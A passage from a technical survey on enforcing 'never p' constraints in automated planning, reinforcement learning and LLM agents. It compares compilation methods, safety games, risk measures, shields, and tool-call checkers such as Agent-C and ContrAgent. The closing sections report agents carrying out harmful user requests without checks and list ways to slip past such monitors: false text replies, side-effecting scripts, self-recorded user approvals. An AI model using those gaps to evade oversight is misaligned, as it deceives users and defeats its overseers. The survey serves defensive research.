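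4. TCORE negates this condition and adds the result, ¬cracked ∧ ¬spilled, to the precondition of driving.

Other actions need no change:

| Action | Effect | R(spilled, action) | Added precondition |
|---|---|---|---|
| drive | spilled, if cracked | cracked ∨ spilled | ¬cracked ∧ ¬spilled |
| load | carrying | spilled | none |
| patch the drum | ¬cracked | spilled | none |
| mop | ¬spilled | false | none |

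For loading and patching, regression returns "spilled" unchanged, which means these actions can't cause a spill. TCORE doesn't need to modify them because it checks that there is no spill in the initial state and blocks every action that could cause one. If there is a spill at the start, TCORE reports that the problem is unsolvable.

Because TCORE tests the state that an action leads to, it also covers the last state of the plan, which TLPlan's published algorithm missed.

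If the drum is cracked, the planner now has to patch it before driving. The patch is needed only because of the delivery, and a robot with nowhere to drive can leave the crack alone. Weld and Etzioni's planner used regression for the same purpose when it copied a file to tape before deleting it. In the button example, an engineer who adds "the light is off" as a precondition of pressing does by hand what TCORE does automatically.

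### Constraints that need memory

To enforce "p at most once", a planner has to know whether p has happened before, and the present state may not contain that information. TCORE stores it in additional propositions, which Bonassi and colleagues call monitoring atoms:

| PDDL3 constraint | Extra proposition | How TCORE enforces the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| `always φ` | none | blocks actions that would make φ false |
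| `at-most-once φ` | φ has been true | blocks actions that would start a second period of φ |
| `sometime-before φ ψ` | ψ has been true | blocks actions that would make φ true too early |
| `sometime φ` | constraint satisfied | records when φ becomes true, and adds the record to the goal |
| `sometime-after φ ψ` | constraint satisfied | cancels the record when φ occurs without ψ, restores it when ψ occurs, and adds it to the goal |

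The first three are safety properties, so TCORE can enforce them by blocking actions. The last two require something to happen, so TCORE turns them into goals.

Each extra proposition can double the number of states. Ten `always` constraints add no states, but ten `at-most-once` constraints could multiply the number by 1,024. A planner may never reach most of these combinations.

### Comparing the methods

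Bonassi and colleagues tested TCORE on 416 problems based on the fifth International Planning Competition. The original problems had preferences instead of hard constraints, so they ran several planners on them, took up to five of the best plans for each problem, and turned the preferences each plan satisfied into hard constraints. Every new problem therefore had a solution.

They compared TCORE with five other systems, including two that use automata. The "exponential" one, from 2006, can produce a translation exponentially larger than the formula, which the "polynomial" one, from 2015, avoids. Another system, the planner OPTIC, handles PDDL3 constraints directly in its search. Each system had 30 minutes per problem, and the table gives the number it solved.

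| Domain | Problems | TCORE | Exponential | OPTIC | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rover | 94 | 92 | 35 | 33 | 0 |
| TPP | 98 | 22 | 58 | 9 | 1 |
| Trucks | 79 | 78 | 41 | 67 | 0 |
| Openstack | 90 | 88 | 78 | 89 | 10 |
| Storage | 55 | 31 | 23 | 30 | 8 |
| **Total** | **416** | **311** | **235** | **228** | **19** |

TCORE did badly on TPP, in which trucks buy goods at markets, because it has to ground a problem before translating it. Grounding replaces a general action such as "drive truck t from x to y" with a separate action for every combination of truck and places. On several TPP problems, TCORE did not finish grounding. The exponential method translates the general actions directly.

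The polynomial method did far worse than the exponential one. Bonassi, Scala and Gerevini found the same ranking in *Planning with PDDL3 Qualitative Constraints for Cost-Optimal Solutions Through Compilation* (2022), where they required the shortest plan instead of any valid plan. They explain that the LTL formulas for PDDL3 constraints don't trigger the exponential growth that gives the exponential method its name. The polynomial method also adds many synchronization actions to keep its automata up to date. Size alone doesn't explain the result, since in Openstack the exponential translation had about 453,000 effects on average after grounding, compared with 12,800 for the polynomial one and 3,900 for TCORE.

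With the better of its optimal planners, TCORE solved 277 of the 416 problems, only 34 fewer than when any valid plan was acceptable. The researchers suggest that the hard part of many of these problems may be satisfying the constraints rather than finding the shortest plan.

### Compiling without grounding

Grounding takes a lot of computation when actions have several parameters. *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an action that picks up a tower of two blocks. The action has one ground version for every ordered pair of blocks, so 100 blocks produce 9,900 versions. The paper's two new methods work on the general, or "lifted", actions.

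LiftedTCORE still uses regression but adds tests of whether two names refer to the same object. Suppose the robot can carry any drum d, which spills if it is cracked, and the user requires that drum 1 never spill. The regression of "drum 1 has spilled" through "carry d" is

(cracked(d) ∧ d = drum1) ∨ spilled(drum1).

One added precondition then covers every drum.

The second method, the Lifted Constraint Compiler (LCC), does not use regression. For □¬p, it adds ¬p to the precondition of every action. The robot can still drive onto the lawn, but once there it can do nothing further. To stop a plan from ending on the lawn, LCC requires every plan to finish with an added action, `fin`, which also has ¬p as a precondition.

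LCC's running time is O(nₐ + n_c), where nₐ is the number of actions and n_c the number of constraints. LiftedTCORE's is O(n_c·n_f^b + nₐ·n_c·n_f²·n_k), where n_f is the number of atoms, n_k is the largest number of arguments an atom takes, and b limits how deeply the constraints nest "for all" and "there exists". The first term is the time to check the initial state, and the second is the time for regression.

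Mantenoglou and colleagues tested the methods on 280 new problems from the seven domains of a more recent planning competition, and on four of the five domains from 2021. In the table, "automata" is a version of the exponential method.

| | LCC | LiftedTCORE | TCORE | Automata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New problems solved (of 280) | 246 | 238 | 245 | 158 |
| Average number of actions after translation | 8 | 7 | 21,000 | not reported |
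| Average translation time, constraints without quantifiers | 0.003 s | 0.023 s | 4.5 s | not reported |
| 2021 problems solved (of 326) | 49 | 39 | 227 | 161 |

The lifted translations are thousands of times smaller, but they solved about as many new problems as TCORE did. One reason is that LAMA, the planner used on all the translated problems, grounds them anyway. The automaton method's total is low partly because it couldn't handle two of the seven domains.

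On the 2021 problems, some of which have hundreds of constraints, the lifted methods did much worse. A lifted method has to change a general action if any version of it could affect a constraint, so the action ends up with long preconditions and many effects. TCORE changes only the ground versions that could affect a constraint. The lifted methods also couldn't run on Storage, one of the four domains, because of a software incompatibility, but Storage has only 55 of the 326 problems.

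Checking one step late also tends to slow planning. Planning was faster with LiftedTCORE than with LCC on 161 of the 234 problems solved with both. In the Quantum domain with quantified constraints, LAMA examined an average of about 408,000 states with LCC and 224 with LiftedTCORE. Sometimes LAMA examined fewer states with LCC. In the Labyrinth domain, also with quantified constraints, it averaged 624 with LCC and 3,028 with LiftedTCORE.

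### Arbitrary LTL formulas

PDDL3 constraints are short and don't nest, so a translator can treat each type separately. For arbitrary formulas, the general approach is to build an automaton and run it alongside the plan.

According to De Giacomo and colleagues, classical planning is PSPACE-complete, and it remains so when the goal is any LTLf formula. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long it takes. A PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class.

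An arbitrary formula doesn't move the problem into a harder class because the planner never needs the whole automaton at once. It can build the parts it needs during the search:

1. With n propositions, a state of the world takes only n bits to store.
2. A state of the automaton is a set of subformulas that the rest of the trajectory has to satisfy. It takes about one bit per subformula, although there may be exponentially many sets.
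3. A procedure that guesses a plan one action at a time has to store only the current pair of states and a step counter, which takes polynomial memory.
4. Computer scientists have proved that any problem solvable by guessing in polynomial memory is also solvable without guessing in polynomial memory.

In the other direction, an end-state goal is itself an LTLf formula, so planning with LTLf goals can't be easier than classical planning.

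A program that writes out the automaton in full loses this advantage. A nondeterministic automaton, which may have several possible next states after the same input, can be exponentially larger than the formula. A deterministic one, which has exactly one, can be doubly exponentially larger. 2¹⁰ is 1,024, but 2 to the power 2¹⁰ has 309 digits. The nondeterministic automaton is enough if each action has only one possible outcome, because the planner then chooses both the actions and the automaton's moves. The planner needs the deterministic one when outcomes are uncertain.

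### The cost of detecting every bad prefix

Detecting a violation of a safety property as soon as it becomes unavoidable can require a very large automaton. Kupferman and Vardi prove that, for an LTL safety formula of length n, an automaton that recognizes every bad prefix needs at most 2^(2^O(n)) states, and for some formulas it needs at least 2^(2^Ω(√n)).

A simpler case from their proofs shows why an automaton can need exponentially many states. In a delivery version of it, a robot has n customers, and at each step it either visits one or receives a signal. The step after the first signal must be a visit to a new customer. If the robot has already visited all n when that signal comes, it can't comply, so the trajectory is a bad prefix even though the robot hasn't yet made a wrong visit. To detect this immediately, an automaton has to track which customers the robot has visited, and there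 are 2ⁿ possible sets.

An automaton that may wait one more step needs only about n states. It guesses which customer the robot will wrongly visit again, then checks that the robot visited that customer before the signal and again right after it. Kupferman and Vardi call an automaton "fine" if it recognizes at least one bad prefix of every violating trajectory, though not necessarily the shortest. For the kinds of safety formula they expect people to write, a fine automaton is no harder to build than an ordinary automaton for violations.

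None of this is a problem for □¬p, because every bad prefix contains a state with p, which the two-state automaton detects immediately.

### Looking backward

The doubly exponential growth arises partly because LTL formulas refer to the future, so after each action the planner has to consider how the rest of the trajectory could go. De Giacomo and colleagues avoid this by using a version of the logic that refers only to the past. Its operators are "yesterday" (Y), which is true if something held in the previous state, and "since" (S), which they use to define "once" (O) and "historically" (H).

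"Always not p" becomes H¬p, evaluated in the last state instead of the first. This is equivalent to ¬Op, "it is not the case that p was once true", and "once" obeys a simple rule:

Op is true now if and only if p is true now or Op was true in the previous state.

A planner can therefore track Op with one extra proposition, "p happened earlier". It starts false, and each action makes it true if p is true in the state where the agent acts or had already happened before then. The goal requires that p is false in the final state and did not happen earlier. When the robot drives across the lawn, the proposition becomes true in s₃ and stays true, so the plan fails at s₄.

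The same technique works for any past-time formula. The translation adds no actions and only one proposition for each subformula with "yesterday" or "since", so its size stays polynomial. For □¬p, it uses one more proposition than TCORE does.

The two versions of the logic can express the same properties, but converting a formula from one to the other can take triply exponential time with the best known algorithms. Users therefore have to write their requirements in the past-time version from the start to benefit from it. This is easy for H¬p and for many requirements about what must already have happened, such as having paid the fare before boarding a bus.

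De Giacomo and colleagues tested 102 block-stacking and 150 elevator problems, and the translated versions took only slightly longer to solve than the originals. The formula was "once the goal", which doesn't rule out any routes, so the result measures the time added by bookkeeping, not the difficulty of planning around a prohibition.

### Blocking a violation or recording it

TCORE blocks actions that would violate □¬p, whereas the past-time translation allows them and makes the goal unreachable afterward. *When Automata Meet Streams* (Zaman and Neary, 2026) compares blocking violations with recording them for robot arms. The paper's planner generates grasps, positions and movements while planning, so it can't ground the problem in advance.

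Their method translates each constraint into a deterministic automaton and adds one proposition, Valid, which starts true if the initial state violates no constraint. Any action that irreversibly violates a constraint makes Valid false, and no action makes it true again. The goal requires Valid to be true. Valid is therefore a two-state automaton like the one for □¬p, except that its "violated" state means at least one of the constraints has been irreversibly violated.

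In the blocking version, the number of actions could grow exponentially with the number of prohibitions. Suppose a user adds m prohibitions, each on two things being true together, such as "never carry glass on gravel". The robot can comply with each one in two ways, in this case by not carrying glass or by staying off gravel, so there are 2ᵐ combinations. Planners such as Fast Downward may create a separate copy of an action for each combination, which is over a million copies for 20 prohibitions. In general, if each of m conditions can be satisfied in up to d ways, there can be up to dᵐ copies. The precondition ¬cracked ∧ ¬spilled causes no such growth because it can be satisfied in only one way.

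In two of Zaman and Neary's three robot settings, the blocking version ran out of time with only a few constraints. In the third, it ran out of memory before planning began. In the recording version, each constraint added 30 to 80 milliseconds of translation time, and grounding took most of the total time.

Zaman and Neary also compared seven translators on 30 PDDL3 problems that need no robot movements. Their own method solved all 30, as did TCORE, the exponential method and the past-time translation. LCC and LiftedTCORE each solved 22, and the polynomial method solved 15. The test is small, with only six underlying tasks, but its results agree with the earlier finding that lifted methods have trouble with many constraints.

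### Longer plans and dead ends

Complexity classes describe the hardest problems of a given size, so they don't predict how a constraint will affect an ordinary problem. □¬p removes states, so it can only reduce the number of plans the planner might consider, but the plans it removes may include the short ones.

Mantenoglou and colleagues give an example from the puzzle Ricochet Robots, in which a pushed robot slides until it hits a wall or another robot. One robot can reach its target in two pushes, east and then north. If the user forbids the square just below the target, where the first push ends, the shortest plan has four pushes, including one that moves another robot into place as a barrier. They looked for constraints that lengthened the best plan but left the problem solvable, and these were harder to find among `always` constraints than among constraints that impose intermediate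 goals. Only 20 of their 140 constraints without quantifiers were `always` constraints, so their results are weaker evidence about prohibitions than about PDDL3 constraints in general.

A constraint can also create dead ends, which are states from which the agent can no longer reach the goal. Planners often miss these because of how they estimate the distance to the goal. A common method ignores everything that actions make false, so a proposition stays true once it has become true. This method detects a dead end only if the goal is unreachable even under that assumption.

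Zaman and Neary use this in their Valid proposition. After a violation, Valid is false and no action can make it true, so the planner detects the dead end immediately.

Dead ends that come before any violation are harder to recognize. Suppose the robot has to collect two cracked drums of paint without spilling any. On the way, it passes a store where it can pick up one or two patches, each enough to repair one drum. It can't return to the store later, so if it leaves with only one patch, it can't bring back both drums without spilling paint. But if a planner's estimate ignores what actions make false, it treats the patch as reusable, so one patch seems enough for both drums. Picking up a second then looks like a wasted action, and the planner may first explore plans that lead into the dead end. Without the constraint, the robot would need no patches and there would be no dead end.

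*Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* (2011) analyzes when this kind of estimate fails. In one of its examples, restricting the direction of travel and access to floors creates dead ends that the planner can't recognize. In domains where such dead ends can occur, they can be arbitrarily deep, so the planner may move through any number of states without detecting that they are hopeless.

*Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem specifically for □¬p, where a condition must stay false throughout the plan. Its planner learns during the search which states inevitably lead to the forbidden condition, so it can discard them earlier. It also uses simplified versions of the planning task to detect when avoidance has become impossible. In a large experiment, these techniques often did better than both compilation and simply discarding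 states where the condition was true.

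## Avoidance under chance, opponents and unknown dynamics

A planner that knows the result of every action can satisfy □¬p by finding one trajectory that never reaches p. When wind, traffic or other people also affect what happens, the agent instead needs a policy that keeps p false whatever they do, or at least makes p unlikely.

### Opponents

The most cautious approach is to plan for the worst case. In a safety game, an agent and an opponent move a token around a graph of states. The agent chooses where the token goes next in some states, and the opponent chooses in the others. The agent wins if the token never enters a state where p is true. The opponent can be a person, or it can stand for wind or a faulty wheel, in which case the agent prepares for every possible outcome.

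Suppose the robot moves among five places, and p again means that it is on the lawn:

| State | Who chooses | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| depot | robot | depot, drive |
| drive | robot | depot, ledge |
| ledge | robot | slope |
| slope | wind | drive, lawn |
| lawn (p) | robot | lawn |

To find the states from which the robot can avoid p forever, a program starts with all five and repeatedly removes any state from which the opponent can force p. It removes one of the agent's states when all the next states are already gone, and one of the opponent's states when at least one is gone. *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* (2014) calls the removed states the attractor of the bad states. Here the program does the following:

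1. It removes the lawn, where p is true.
2. It removes the slope, because the wind can push the robot onto the lawn.
3. It removes the ledge, because the only way off it is down the slope.
4. It keeps the drive, because the robot can go back to the depot, and it keeps the depot, because the robot can stay there. Nothing more changes, so it stops.

The robot can therefore avoid the lawn forever from the depot or the drive, as long as it never moves to the ledge. On the ledge, p is still false and the robot may get back to the drive if the wind drops, but it cannot guarantee this.

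A robot on the ledge has not produced a bad prefix for □¬p, because the definition of a bad prefix does not account for what the robot and the wind can do. The removal procedure accounts for both, so it finds the point at which the robot can no longer be sure of avoiding p. It also tests for harm that comes after a plan's last state, such as the explosion after a plan that lights a fuse. If a plan ends in a state that the procedure has not removed, the agent can still avoid p afterward, provided the model is right.

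The remaining states form what *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022) calls a closed set. The agent can always choose a move that stays inside the set, and none of the opponent's moves leave it. "The agent is in the closed set" is therefore an invariant of the kind engineers use to prove □¬p.

Finding the attractor takes time proportional to the number of connections in the graph. For each of the agent's states, the program keeps a count of the next states it hasn't removed, and it removes the state when the count reaches zero, so it has to look at each connection only once. *Automata-based Quantitative Verification* (2020) gives the time for solving a safety game as O(|V| + |E|), where |V| is the number of states and |E| the number of connections.

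The graph may be exponentially larger than the domain description. In *Automata-Theoretic Foundations of FOND Planning for LTLf and LDLf Goals*, De Giacomo and Rubin analyze the complexity of planning with uncertain outcomes separately for the domain and the goal. The problem is EXPTIME-complete in the size of the domain description, so the worst cases take exponential time. It is 2EXPTIME-complete in the size of an LTLf goal, so the time can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Constructing a controller from an arbitrary LTL or LTLf specification is also 2EXPTIME-complete. A plain □¬p avoids the growth caused by the formula because its automaton has only two states.

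The extra exponential comes from making the automaton deterministic. The formula ◇□¬p means "at some point the robot leaves the lawn for good", and a nondeterministic automaton for it guesses when that point has come. If the agent makes the guess, it has to know whether the wind will blow it back later. If the opponent makes the guess, it can put it off forever, so the automaton never accepts, even when the robot has left for good. A deterministic automaton avoids both problems because it makes no guesses. De Giacomo and Rubin also prove that for some goals every successful strategy needs doubly exponential memory.

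Goals about the past are also easier to plan for when outcomes are uncertain. De Giacomo and colleagues show that such planning is EXPTIME-complete in both the domain and the formula for goals in their past-time logic.

Planners sometimes simplify the problem by assuming fairness, which means that if the agent repeats an action in the same state infinitely often, every possible outcome occurs infinitely often. A robot can then count on opening a sticky door if it keeps trying. But fairness doesn't help the robot avoid anything. De Giacomo and Rubin count every finite trajectory as fair, including one in which the first gust puts the robot on the grass. If the robot kept going back to the slope, fairness would guarantee that it eventually reached the grass.

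### Chance

Treating the wind as an opponent ignores how often it blows. A Markov decision process (MDP) replaces the opponent with probabilities, so that each action has a fixed probability of leading to each next state. Since □¬p is equivalent to ¬◇p, the best achievable probability of avoidance is

max P(□¬p) = 1 − min P(◇p),

where the maximum and minimum range over the agent's policies.

The highest achievable probability of satisfying □¬p from state s is 1 − v(s), where v(s) is the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching p. The value of v(s) is 1 where p is true and 0 in the states that remain after the removal procedure. Everywhere else, it is the minimum, over the available actions, of the expected value of v at the next state. If the wind on the slope pushes the robot onto the lawn one time in ten, then v(slope) = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1, and v(ledge) is also 0.1. A robot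 on the ledge can therefore satisfy □¬p with probability 0.9, although it could not guarantee □¬p if the wind were an opponent.

Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023) note in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* that, for several common types of automaton, a program can find an optimal policy in time polynomial in the size of the MDP combined with the automaton. For □¬p, combining the two at most doubles the number of states in the MDP.

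The probability of □¬p is a poor way to compare policies when the agent can never escape risk. Suppose every place is exposed to the wind, and each step carries a risk r > 0 of landing on the lawn. The robot stays off the lawn for T steps with probability (1 − r)ᵀ, which approaches 0 as T grows, however small r is. On an infinite trajectory, a policy with a risk of 0.001 per step and one with a risk of 0.1 both satisfy □¬p with probability 0, so a planner that maximizes this probability ranks them equally.

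Other measures break the tie, but each has a weakness:

| Measure | r = 0.001 | r = 0.1 | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of never reaching p | 0 | 0 | treats both policies as equally bad |
| Probability of no p in ten steps | 0.990 | 0.349 | ignores everything after the tenth step |
| At most a 1% risk in ten steps | passes | fails | treats all policies that pass as equally good |
| Expected number of steps until p | 1,000 | 10 | can hide a high chance of an early violation |
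| Expected penalty, if reaching p at step k costs 0.99ᵏ | 0.090 | 0.908 | gives late violations almost no weight |

The choice of a finite horizon can reverse a decision. Suppose the robot could instead take a single 5% risk and then be out of the wind forever. Over ten steps, the constant risk of 0.001 per step looks better, with a 0.990 probability of avoidance compared with 0.95. For horizons of 52 steps or more, the single risk is better.

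If the threshold applies to each task separately, the total risk grows as the agent repeats the task, so a robot that keeps the risk within 1% on every delivery will probably go on the lawn eventually. A threshold for the whole infinite trajectory doesn't solve this, because no policy can meet any threshold below 100% when each delivery carries a constant risk.

The expected time until a violation is an average, so a few long runs can dominate it. A policy that puts the robot on the lawn at the first step in half of its runs and at step 10,000 in the rest averages about 5,000 steps, so by this measure it beats the policy with a constant risk of 0.001. If a policy has any chance of avoiding p forever, its expected time is infinite, even if it violates □¬p immediately in 99 runs out of 100.

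Discounting makes later violations count for less. The penalty in the table equals the probability that p happens before the run ends, if each step goes ahead with probability 0.99. A violation that is certain to happen at step 1,000 therefore receives a penalty of only about 0.00004, less than the penalty for a one-in-10,000 chance of violation at the first step. Perez and colleagues note that discounted versions of LTL differ significantly in meaning from the original logic. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier proof that no translation of "eventually reach the target" into discounted rewards preserves optimal, or even nearly optimal, policies in general.

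### Unknown dynamics

An agent that doesn't know the probabilities has to estimate them, and small errors can greatly change the probability of □¬p on an infinite trajectory. If the risk per step is one in a billion rather than 0, that probability falls from 1 to 0, whereas over 100 steps it falls by only about one in ten million.

Reinforcement learning researchers often ask whether an objective is PAC-learnable ("probably approximately correct"). A user chooses an error ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must produce a policy whose chance of success is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples it needs may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ, and the numbers of states and actions.

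*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary, meaning that its truth is always settled within some fixed number of steps. "No p in the first 100 steps" is finitary. The formula □¬p is not, because after any number of steps without p, p may still occur later. ◇q is not finitary either, so neither the safety property □¬p nor the eventuality goal ◇q is PAC-learnable.

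The proof uses two environments that an agent may be unable to tell apart. In a lawn version, a robot must pull one of two levers at each step. With probability r, the pull moves the robot permanently, to a garage with one lever and onto the lawn with the other. Otherwise nothing happens. The left lever leads to the garage in one environment, and the right lever does in the other.

1. A robot that always pulls the garage lever satisfies □¬p with probability 1. A robot that always pulls the other lever satisfies it with probability 0, because it reaches the lawn sooner or later.
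2. After N pulls, the probability that nothing has happened yet is (1 − r)ᴺ.
3. In that case the data look the same in both environments. No policy is close to optimal in both, so in at least one of them the learner has at most an even chance of choosing well.
4. The learner therefore fails in that environment with probability at least ½(1 − r)ᴺ. To keep this below δ, N must be at least log(2δ) / log(1 − r).

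With δ = 0.1, the robot needs at least 1,609 pulls if r is 0.001, and about 1.6 million if r is one in a million. Both environments have three states and two actions whatever the value of r, so no polynomial in the permitted quantities can bound N. The result holds even if the learner can sample any action in any state without first reaching that state.

This argument does not apply to finitary objectives, because rare events matter little over a fixed number of steps. If r is one in a million, a robot that pulls the wrong lever 100 times has about a 0.01% chance of reaching the lawn, so a learner that never discovers the danger is still close to optimal.

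Yang and colleagues also tested existing learning algorithms in an environment of this kind, where the goal was to reach the good state. As they lowered r from 0.1 to 0.001, the algorithms needed many more samples to have a 90% chance of producing a nearly optimal policy.

Later positive results avoid the theorem by making stronger assumptions or giving weaker guarantees. One such assumption is a known lower bound on every nonzero transition probability. If no possible outcome has a probability below 0.01, trying an action 459 times gives at least a 99% chance of seeing any particular possible outcome. The learner can therefore find out which transitions are possible, which is all the removal procedure needs to find the states from which the learner can avoid p forever.

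In *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2024) use this assumption for goals of the form ¬Avoid U Goal. Their algorithm also needs to be able to return to the initial state after each attempt. Its regret, the total gap between the best policy's success probability and those of the policies it tried, grows in proportion to √K over K attempts, so the average regret per attempt approaches zero. They show that a learner can reduce any LTL objective to this form once it knows which transitions are possible. For □¬p, the goal is to reach, without encountering p, a state from which the agent can avoid p forever.

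Perez and colleagues assume instead that the learner knows roughly how long a run takes to settle into its long-term behavior. They define this time, the ε-recurrence time, as the smallest T such that a run of T steps visits every state in some inescapable group twice with probability at least 1 − ε. A lower bound on the transition probabilities gives an upper bound on T, but this bound can be very loose. With five states, a smallest transition probability of 0.1 and ε = 0.1, it is about three million steps.

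The algorithm treats every unfamiliar action as certain to succeed until the agent has tried it a set number of times. This is an efficient way to find a goal but a dangerous way to learn avoidance, because the agent assumes an unknown button is perfectly safe and has a reason to press it. The guarantee covers only the policy the agent ends up with, so the agent may violate the avoidance requirement while it is learning.

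Palasamudram and colleagues need no prior bound, but their guarantee holds only in the limit. At stage k, their algorithm guesses that the smallest transition probability is 1/2ᵏ and sets the permitted error and the permitted failure probability to the same value. Eventually the guess is low enough, and the permitted error is smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail. From some stage on, every policy the algorithm produces is therefore optimal. That stage depends on the unknown transition probabilities, so an observer can't tell whether the algorithm has reached it.

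An agent that must limit violations while it learns needs some knowledge from the start. *Probabilistic Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Policy-Switching* (2024) presents a method that keeps the probability of satisfying a constraint above a chosen threshold in every episode, including the first. The agent needs to know which outcomes of each action are possible and which are nearly certain, but not their exact probabilities.

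### Shields

Another way to protect a learning agent is to add a shield, a program that checks each action before the agent performs it. The shield allows only actions that satisfy the constraint, whatever the agent has learned, and it may choose a replacement for an action it blocks.

How early a shield has to act depends on the environment. In the five-state example, a shield that only checks whether the next place is the lawn would let the robot move to the ledge and then to the slope, where the wind controls its movement. A shield based on the removal procedure blocks the move to the ledge. This shield needs a model of where each action might lead, but not the probability of each outcome.

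Shields can also control robots that take instructions in natural language. Safety Chip, a 2024 system, translates LTL formulas into a filter that removes unsafe actions from a robot's options. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) includes Safety Chip in its review of related work and applies the same idea to software agents.

### Checking the tool calls of language-model agents

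A large language model agent acts by making tool calls, which are requests to run a program, for example to look up an order or issue a refund. Many rules for such agents concern the sequence of calls. For example, a customer service agent must identify the user before it opens an order.

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, which checks each call against rules of this kind before the call runs. Developers write the rules in a small language with these basic forms:

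| Form | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Forall | every call to a tool meets a condition | never delete the directory `/root` |
| Exists | some call to a tool meets a condition | create a particular resource |
| Before | an earlier call must come first | identify the user before opening an order |
| After | a later call must follow | close every file after opening it |
| Seq | two calls must both happen, in order | use a resource, then dispose of it |

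A Forall rule is an "always not p" constraint on actions. A Before rule is also a safety property, but After, Exists and Seq rules require something to happen.

Rules can also refer to the results of earlier calls and to stored data. The rule for opening an order requires that the agent has already found the user's ID, that this ID matches the order's owner and that the order exists. Agent-C enforces it as follows:

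1. It keeps a trace of every call, with its arguments, its output and the relevant stored data at the time.
2. When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into logical formulas.
3. A solver, which is a program that tests whether formulas can all be true together, looks for some continuation of the trace that would satisfy the rules. If there is none, the proposed call would complete a bad prefix.
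4. Agent-C runs the call only if the solver finds that a continuation exists. Otherwise it discards the call and has the model generate another. After a fixed number of failures, it records an error that the model can read at the next step.

If the solver runs out of time, Agent-C discards the call, so a timeout can prevent useful work but can't let a violation through.

With open-weight models, Agent-C can resume from the point where the faulty call began. Companies that host closed models don't provide the access this requires, so Agent-C has to resend the whole prompt. On retail tasks with the small model Qwen3-8B, Agent-C used an average of 359 output tokens per request and completed 42% of tasks when it resumed from the start of the call, compared with 600 tokens and 37% when it resent the prompt.

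Agent-C can't make the model fulfill an After rule. If the model tries to finish while a file is still open, Agent-C ends the run in an error state. The proof that Agent-C obeys its rules covers runs that end normally.

Kamath and colleagues tested it on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer service conversations. Conformance is the share of tasks in which the agent followed the policy, and utility is the share in which it followed the policy and completed the task.

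| Model and tasks | Conformance without Agent-C | Conformance with Agent-C | Utility without Agent-C | Utility with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 100% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 100% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
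| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

They also wrote 17 retail and 17 airline tasks in which the user tries to make the agent break the policy. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in five of the 17 retail tasks (29%). With Agent-C, no model carried out any of the harmful requests.

Two other safeguards enforced the rules less reliably. On the ordinary retail tasks with Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec, which uses hand-written rules, reached 84% conformance. DynaGuard, which uses a second language model to judge each action, reached 77%, and its utility was only 10%. On the airline tasks with the same model, AgentSpec had slightly higher utility than Agent-C (38.7% compared with 35.8%).

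Agent-C improved utility, whereas in the study described earlier from Dantas and colleagues' review, safeguards blocked most unsafe actions but agents completed few tasks both safely and correctly. The studies used different models and rules, so their figures aren't directly comparable. But Agent-C gives the model another chance to find a permitted call, which probably helps. If it blocks an attempt to open an order, for example, the model can identify the user and then continue.

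Agent-C's checks increased Qwen3-32B's average time across the ordinary tasks by 44%, from 333 seconds to 480. The average was 409 seconds with AgentSpec and 494 with DynaGuard. Agent-C used about 3% more graphics memory than the unrestricted agent.

Xiao and colleagues' system, ContrAgent, compiles LTLf rules into deterministic automata before the task, so it doesn't have to run a solver while the agent works. Each check only evaluates some simple tests and updates the automata. Xiao and colleagues report delays per call orders of magnitude shorter than those of the safeguards they compared it with. But the rules can only use a fixed set of tests, such as whether the agent called a given tool, whether an argument matches a pattern or how many calls the agent has made.

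Each ContrAgent rule has an assumption about the environment and a guarantee about the agent. ContrAgent blocks any action that would permanently violate either one. An agent therefore can't free itself from a guarantee by using a tool call to make the assumption false, as the robot did when it blocked the street with a trailer.

### What the checks miss

A check on tool calls covers only what passes through the tools. When a model answers in plain text, Agent-C checks whether the rules allow the run to end but doesn't check the text's content, so the agent could tell a customer that a refund has gone through when it hasn't. ContrAgent can search the text for patterns, which would catch a card number but not a false statement phrased in an unexpected way.

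A single call can also do more than its name and arguments show. A rule against deleting `/root` with one tool does not stop a script from deleting the same files, unless the developers have written a rule for that too. Action constraints in general have this weakness, and it matters more when an agent can write and run its own programs.

The trace may contain unverified claims. For tasks where the user has to approve an action, Kamath and colleagues added a tool that only records the approval. The model calls this tool itself, so it could record an approval the user never gave, and the rule would then allow the action.

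Agent-C also assumes that no other process changes the stored data. If a customer's order changes between the check and the refund, the refund may violate the policy even though the check was correct when Agent-C made it.

The guarantee applies to the formal rules, which may not match what the designer meant. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the retail rules from the English policy, an agent using them achieved the same conformance and utility as with the handwritten rules, but this result covers one policy and one agent. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which only 25% to 34% of language models' translations into PDDL had the right meaning.

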